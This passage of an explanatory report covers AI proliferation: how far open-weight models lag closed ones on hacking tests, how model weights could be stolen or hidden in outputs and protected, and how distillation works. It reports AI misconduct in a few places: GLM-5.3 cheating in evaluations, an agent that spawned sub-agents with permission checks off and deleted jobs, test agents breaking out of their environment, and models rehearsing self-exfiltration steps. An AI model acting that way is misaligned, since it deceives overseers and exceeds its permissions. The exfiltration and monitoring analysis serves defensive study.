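years. If the cost of a given ability halves every six months, as in the estimate Kembery cites, efficiency quadruples in a year. If both developers also spend 2.5 times as much each year (an invented figure), *G* is 10. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is then 12 months behind, and one with a third of it is just under six months behind. Neither ever catches up, and neither falls further back.

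A follower whose budget stays fixed falls further behind. For an actor that has a tenth of the leader's computing power today, the 20-month wait calculated earlier grows to 28 months for the model the leader trains a year from now. The formula assumes that followers learn nothing from the leader, but published research and distillation reduce the computing power they need to catch up.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model with a given level of performance on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) has also fallen, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that pace, a task that costs $1,000 this year would cost $100 to $200 next year.

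### Measuring the lag

The lag is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one. To measure it, a researcher takes an open-weight model's score on a test, finds the first closed model that scored as high, and subtracts the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) does this for software and office work, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) does it for hacking. The table lists their results alongside others from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI.

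| Date of estimate | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 | AISI |
| July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| August 2026 | Coding, research and office work | 4.8–6 | Cloutier and colleagues |
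| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 | Barry |

Epoch AI's general index combines many benchmarks into one score. For the May estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months.

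The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

Another Epoch AI figure supports the longer estimate. The best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed models, which Epoch finds have gained about 14 points per year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. An open-weight model therefore becomes statistically indistinguishable from the closed one after about four months, but takes about six or seven to actually match it.

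The increase from 3.5 to 4 months is too small to show that the gap has widened. The Epoch AI estimate from October has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two figures were calculated slightly differently. The gap has also varied widely around its average. In mid-2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, but the gap reopened that September when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

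Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the gap moves in cycles, in which one company finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, and others then work out how it did so. They divide the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and ask how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Wait |
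|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

They conclude that the wait halves with each era, but this is based on only three waits, and the pattern depends on which closed models are compared. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, kept its lead for six months. In the first era, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after about seven months. Waits have clearly become shorter since GPT-3, but the evidence that they are still halving is much weaker.

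### Hacking

AISI's hacking tests are more relevant to dangerous capabilities than a general index is. The July results cover two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The lag was 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The short tasks each test one skill, such as breaking a cipher, attacking a website, or working out what a program does without its source code. There are 70, and AISI sorts them by the human experience they call for:

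| Level | Human equivalent | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

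The longer test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. An attacker who has already got in must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then.

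The lag is probably longer on the network because errors compound over a chain of steps. If a model gets through each step with probability 95%, it completes all 32 only 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 98% per step, it completes them 52% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one. Still, a weakness that barely shows on single tasks can determine whether a long attack succeeds. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

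AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the model, released in June, to be level with Opus 4.6 in hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall. That is a lag of about four months in hacking and six in general ability.

Within weeks, the next open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models finished in six or seven. The network is easier to attack than a real one in several ways, since nobody defends it, setting off an alert has no consequences for the attacker, and the designers made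 sure a way through exists.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

An open-weight model that matched the April 2026 jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would be a good test of how quickly a sudden advance spreads. GLM-5.3 is the best candidate.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the closest comparison, which comes from the Anthropic researchers who concluded that such models had arrived. In ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a second test of 100 tasks in open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the best closed model in February, scored zero on this test, so GLM-5.3 can do something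 they could not.

Barry's broader index places GLM-5.3 at a level that closed models had reached before the Mythos announcement. Both results may be right. Less than five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 seems to have nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks from known flaws, without matching it at hacking in general.

Some of GLM-5.3's scores may overstate its abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, but in separate evaluations it broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating.

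The closed models have meanwhile moved on. Z.ai's own launch figures, as given in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

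The ExploitBench percentages are much higher than Anthropic's counts of complete attacks because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. By these figures, there was no lag in finding flaws but a large lag in exploiting them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers must also exploit them, so this model's uneven catch-up favours defenders somewhat.

### Cost and hardware

Open-weight models were also much cheaper than the closed models they matched. AISI compared developers' advertised prices, counting only tasks that both models solved every time.

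| Model | 100-million-token run on the network | Average per short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times. The extra attempts are little use on a network where V4-Pro always stalls at the same step, but they help a great deal when the model sometimes succeeds. A model that completes an attack one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, however, because it was tested in only ten runs. On a real network, repeated failures might alert the defenders.

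These prices are for hosted access. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has to run the model privately, and the largest models need dozens of specialised chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 were about as good as the best models overall from 6 to 12 months before. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, a little over 7 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

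The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. It has to hold the model's weights, a record of the conversation so far, and about 2 gibibytes of overhead (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch assumed that each weight is compressed to about half a byte and that the conversation is fairly short, needing 6.6 gibibytes. On a card with 29.8 gibibytes, this leaves room for about 40 billion weights. But models that reason at length write much more. Epoch estimates that the conversation could then need 15 gibibytes, which would leave room for only about 25 billion weights. A long hacking session would also take up more memory, so the lag for that kind of work is probably longer than the headline figure.

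This measurement is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI lists no newer one among its findings on open models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk by a practitioner, Osman (2026) forecasts that a single gaming card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed model in hacking. If the forecast is right, the best closed model's hacking ability will take about two years to reach a home computer, which agrees with Toner's estimate for a fixed task.

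### What could bias the estimates

Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a well-known benchmark, which raises its score more than its ability. Makers of open-weight models seem to do this more than makers of closed models. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private ones. Tuning for the test would explain the difference, but two other factors could contribute. To keep private questions from leaking, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The private benchmarks also lean towards different subjects. Even so, a lag measured on public tests alone is probably an underestimate.

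Measurements that start from a release date also leave out the time a closed model spends inside the company. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as they assume for the sake of argument, Anthropic released its public model Fable 5 114 days later. A six-month lag becomes almost ten months when measured from 114 days earlier. Makers of open-weight models also hold them for a while before release, but the measured lag already includes that delay. The shorter figure is the relevant one for an outside defender who learns of a capability only when the developer announces it.

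People get better at using a model after its release, which creates a bias in the other direction. AISI did not tune its methods to the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 suggest that the effect can be large. They came entirely from later training, so somebody with Z.ai's skill and computing power could in principle have produced them from the weights that Z.ai published in June. Few people have either, but for those who have both, the release of the base model is the date that matters.

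Most of the estimates are slow to reflect sudden jumps in capability, because they measure how old the closed models are that today's open-weight models can match. When a company releases a much better closed model, the estimated lag does not change that day. It then grows by a day each day until an open-weight model catches up. The gap in points widens as soon as the new model is released.

Measuring the lag forward from the closed model's release instead creates a different problem, because open-weight models have not yet matched some advances. Suppose closed models make ten advances on the same day and open-weight models match six of them after an average of four months. Including the other four can only raise that average. For this reason, AISI warns that its July estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

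Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so differences between countries also affect the estimates. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag between open and closed models would disappear immediately if a leading American company released the weights of its best model.

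### From a score to an adequate substitute

A benchmark score is only a rough guide to whether a model can do the particular job an attacker needs. GLM-5.3 was good enough to turn published Firefox fixes into attacks for about $1,000 per version, although better closed models existed. Conversely, Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work, partly because of the tools around it.

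With that caution, the measured lags give a rough check on the acquisition rates in earlier sections. If an actor waits for an open-weight model, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 to 3 per year. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers was 0.95 per year, or a wait of just over a year. That now looks too slow, at least for hacking. It may still be about right for an attacker who needs a model to complete a long operation, and too fast for one who has only a gaming graphics card.

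### Biology

There is much less public evidence on biology. AISI says not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, and none of the lags above concerns help with biological weapons. Testers have reason to keep biological tests private, because a detailed account of what a model gets right could help an attacker.

When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, even a version it had trained further for biology performed worse than its closed model o3, released in April. The open model therefore lagged by at least three and a half months on OpenAI's tests, but the tests don't show how much longer the lag was. Later assessments provide more information about safeguards than about ability. CAISI, for instance, finds that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer biology questions than other models do.

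The general results suggest that textbook knowledge spreads quickly. On one benchmark in Epoch's graphics-card study, a set of graduate-level science questions, the lag was 7.4 months. Such questions do not test whether a model can help a novice work out why an experiment failed, an ability that may matter more for making a pathogen. A would-be bioterrorist also needs more than a model, so the lag in model ability is only part of the delay before an attack becomes possible.

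## Whether model weights can be kept secure

The lags in the previous section apply only to people who do not have the closed model's weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the capability immediately, without the hosted service's safeguards, and perhaps before the developer has released the model to anyone.

### What a thief has to take

To use a stolen model, an attacker needs its weights, its architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together) and enough chips to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, argues that the weights are the best of these to guard. The architecture is harder to guard because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might work it out from the weights. The weights contain the result of the whole training run, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4,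 and hardly anyone needs to read the complete file.

The file is also very large. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The time it takes to send that much data depends on the connection:

| Speed of connection | Time to send 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 31 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 13 days |
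| 1 megabit a second | 130 days |

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed that developers cap the total amount of data that can leave their servers. If the cap is low enough, even an attacker who has taken complete control of the servers can't get the weights out in a reasonable time. Such a cap is simpler to enforce than most security measures because it works even if the developer has missed the software flaw that let the attacker in.

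Capping outgoing data is difficult because customers' answers leave by the same connection that stolen weights would. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of an advanced model. A cap high enough to let all the answers out would therefore also let the model out in about a day.

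A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A thief could avoid causing such an outage by using only the spare capacity. For example, if customers use 1 terabyte a day and the developer caps outgoing data at 1.2 terabytes to allow for busy periods, the thief has 0.2 terabytes a day and needs a week to take 1.4 terabytes of weights. If the developer also compresses its text by a hypothetical factor of ten before sending it and keeps the same 20% margin, the spare capacity drops to 0.02 terabytes a day and the theft takes 70 days. Weights already quantized to 4 bits would not compress nearly as much as text.

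The theft would probably take less than 70 days. If five data centres hold the same model and the thief has broken into all of them, the thief can send a different fifth of the file from each and finish in 14 days. The thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, though this makes the model somewhat worse.

The cap helps only if the developer notices the intruder before the theft is complete. In July 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to notice suspicious activity on its own network after its test agents began a break-out that reached Hugging Face. In 11 days, a thief could copy 1.4 terabytes over a connection of only 12 megabits a second.

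### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a server could also hide the weights in the answers it sends. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and the attacker can use those choices to encode data while the text still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes to detect this by checking whether the genuine model would have produced the outgoing answers. The scheme does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

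This channel is slow even if nobody checks it. If the attacker hides one bit in each token, and a token is about four bytes of text, a terabyte of text carries about 31 gigabytes of hidden data, so sending the whole file would take 45 days. The attacker also has to collect the answers, and with accounts that receive 1% of the traffic, that would take more than 12 years.

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and runs it on the service its customers use. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company has also started signing all its internal token traffic, and this has so far caught one harmless glitch.

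Upload limits and output checks would not stop someone from carrying a copy of the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold 1.4 terabytes.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model's weights, in nine categories. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing a data centre by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

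RAND warns that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the nine categories gives an attacker an independent 5% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. Blocking one category completely lowers this only to 34%, while halving the chance of success in all nine lowers it to 20%.

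The study then defines five classes of attacker and a security level to match each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a log of every sensitive interaction |
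| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices for weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

Security is layered because a strong attacker will probably know a way through some of the layers. If each layer independently stops half of attacks, 25% get through two layers, 6% get through four and 0.4% get through eight. In practice, one bribed administrator may be able to bypass several layers at once, so reducing the number of people with access matters so much at SL3 and above.

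The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about upload limits, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal business and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

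They did agree on confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects the weights only while they are stored or transmitted, because a server has to decrypt them to run the model. RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production in 2024. It judged SL5 impossible at that time and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

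### Where the leading developers stand

No leading developer seems to claim SL4 or SL5 for its commercial models. Anthropic has published the most detail. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a standard called ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls. One was a "preliminary" limit on outgoing data, which the company hoped to tighten until it would be very hard to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

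Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes protection against "most non-state attackers", including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It defines sophisticated insiders broadly, as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

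This standard falls between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale, since SL3 should stop disgruntled employees as well as crime syndicates. Anthropic used to promise more. The change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until a revision on May 14, 2025, the same month the company brought ASL-3 into force.

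Google DeepMind set itself a similar target in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. This level combines RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Outsiders have little way to check whether a company has met such a target.

OpenAI tightened its security for GPT-6 Astra, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) rates as "Critical" for hacking. This rating means that the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had already started to isolate its test environments and restrict their network access during development. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches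 Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI encrypts checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. These measures are sensible, since an unguarded checkpoint is as useful to a thief as the finished model, but listing them does not show which attackers they would stop.

Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the industry than it commits to itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. In the policy, Anthropic separates these recommendations from its own plans and explains that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because a developer that did so could fall behind less careful rivals.

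Strong security also slows research. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose. It did not test equally strict physical security. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. Its roadmap sets a target of July 1, 2027 for broadly hardening its systems. In the same roadmap, the company says it is plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams by early 2027, so the most valuable weights may exist before the hardening is complete.

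Securing model weights is also getting harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, relays Anthropic's view that no leading developer can yet stop nation-states that use novel attack chains. Anthropic already serves its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and it expects to have more computing sites to defend, at providers whose security varies. It also expects attackers to gain from AI faster than defenders do.

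### Weights that have leaked

Only a few leaks of valuable weights are public, and all of them are more than two years old.

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI story-writing and image generation. Its source code and the weights of its image model soon appeared online for anyone to download. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights with other image models, so the copies kept spreading under other names.

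Meta lost control of LLaMA within about a week of sharing it with approved researchers in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and can be transferred in 17 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. By mid-March, a Stanford team had built Alpaca on a LLaMA model, and many others soon published their own variants.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Users copied and modified it too. RAND cites LLaMA and miqu as evidence that developers had lost control of a leading model and could not recover it at least once, and perhaps twice.

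Two of these three leaks needed no break-in, because Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders and one recipient was enough to spread them. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how well a company can guard weights it never shares. They are better evidence of what happens after a leak, since none of the three companies could recover its model.

### Breaches that did not reach the weights

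Several security failures made headlines in 2026, but there was no sign that weights had left a company. The closest to a capability leak involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then restricting to selected defenders. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key, and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and cut off the access within 90 minutes. If the contractors had taken the weights instead, the tip would have come too late to prevent the theft.

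Anthropic exposed some of its source code in 2026. Source code can show competitors how a product works, but the weights are stored separately. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in October that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said the intrusion exposed some customer contact details but no weights, source code or conversations.

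The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign of access to weights. A microphone can't capture weights, but it could pick up research methods, which are often short enough to explain in a meeting. RAND's follow-up study on protecting such methods lists 44 ways to steal them and concludes that they are harder to protect than weights, because so many people know them and so many documents describe them. Stolen methods help a rival develop a capability independently, and upload limits would not prevent their theft.

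AI agents can also cause the kind of harm an insider could. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared, but an agent that copied a file would have left a less obvious trace. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

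In controlled tests, models have carried out many of the separate steps needed to copy their own weights to another computer, but there is no established case of a model spreading by itself in the wild. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to escape. Mowshowitz doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because the company did not notice three real intrusions by its models during tests until it reviewed old records. OpenAI monitors Astra's agents during training and testing, and can interrupt risky activity. Upload limits that slow a human thief would also slow a model.

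### Why so few thefts are public

Good security may partly explain why so few thefts by criminals are on record. The leading developers designed their controls to stop such attackers. Criminals who stole a famous model would also probably try to sell it, demand a ransom or publish it, and any of these would likely expose the theft. If each such theft had an even chance of becoming public, there would be only a 3% chance that five would all stay hidden. The lack of recent leaks is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have rarely succeeded.

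The lack of publicly known thefts is much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which have strong reasons to keep their thefts secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. If a state's theft has a 10% chance of becoming public, there is a 59% chance that five thefts would all stay hidden. The companies say they can't reliably stop such attackers, so good security is a poor explanation for the lack of known thefts.

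A developer may also know about a theft and not announce it. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months. Requiring developers to disclose thefts in these reports would make the public record more informative, although it would not reveal thefts that developers had missed.

Finally, theft may not have been worth the trouble. Someone who steals a closed model gains only the four to seven months before a comparable open-weight model is available, and still needs the hardware to run it. A company that wants a similar model can also distil the closed one. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive by comparison as developers verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder. Commey's model predicts this kind of switching between pathways.

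The comparison already favours theft for models that a developer keeps to itself. Anthropic's August report describes one such model, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and used only internally. Outsiders can't distil a model without access to its outputs, and no open-weight equivalent may exist yet. A rival that wants the capability early must therefore build it independently or steal the weights.

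## Whether distillation can be stopped

Someone can distil a closed model without getting past the security around its weights, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells. To stop it, the developer has to distinguish the few customers who will train a rival model on those answers from the many who won't.

### From prompts to a trained model

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", usually in five steps:

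1. The distiller picks a skill, such as writing software, and prepares thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. The teacher answers them. The distiller stores the answers, along with whatever the service shows of the teacher's reasoning.
3. The distiller throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers until it produces similar ones.
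5. The student practises on problems with checkable solutions, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. This last step is called reinforcement learning.

In step 4, training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a prompt *x* and a stored answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

−log P(*y*₁ | *x*) − log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − log P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) − …

where P is the probability the student gives to each token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a 90% chance adds only 0.1.

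"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial services don't reveal those, so distillers now copy the text instead, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

The teacher's reasoning, or chain of thought, is especially useful because it contains the steps that led to the final answer, which may be just a single number. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes how a teacher can also write practice problems, remove errors from training data, and grade the student's attempts. A capable grader matters most when there is no simple way to check the work, such as when the student has translated a large program into another programming language and every feature must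 still work.

Distillation also makes step 5 more productive, because a student learns little from a problem it never solves. Suppose the student attempts a hard problem 64 times. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.6%. If training on the teacher's answers raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance of at least one success rises to 47%.

### What the student learns

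Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives AIME, MATH and GPQA scores for smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
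| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA. Skills that rest on a method seem to transfer well, but broad knowledge transfers badly. Epoch AI notes that the "mini" models OpenAI distils from its own larger ones also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Even skills transfer unevenly. Lambert says researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict.

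A distiller interested in dangerous capabilities may need only a narrow skill, and Epoch AI expects the savings to be largest there.

Distillation often doesn't copy the teacher's safeguards. The provider's filters and account bans apply only to the model it hosts. The teacher's refusals could transfer, but only if the training set contains examples of them, and a distiller who asks about coding will collect few refusals and can delete those. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep the original safeguards. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, and can use the teacher's outputs to train in the restrictions it wants. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

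### The accusations

In that report, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
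| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Outsiders can't check the metadata, but some of the behaviour Anthropic describes is hard to explain as ordinary use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

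Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models by "obfuscated methods", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported an attack on Gemini that involved about 100,000 queries, without naming a company.

On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning where a user could read it, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw the first activity on July 1 and recorded 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. There were 15,000 such users by July 28, when the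 company says it fully stopped the operation. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for this, citing security reasons.

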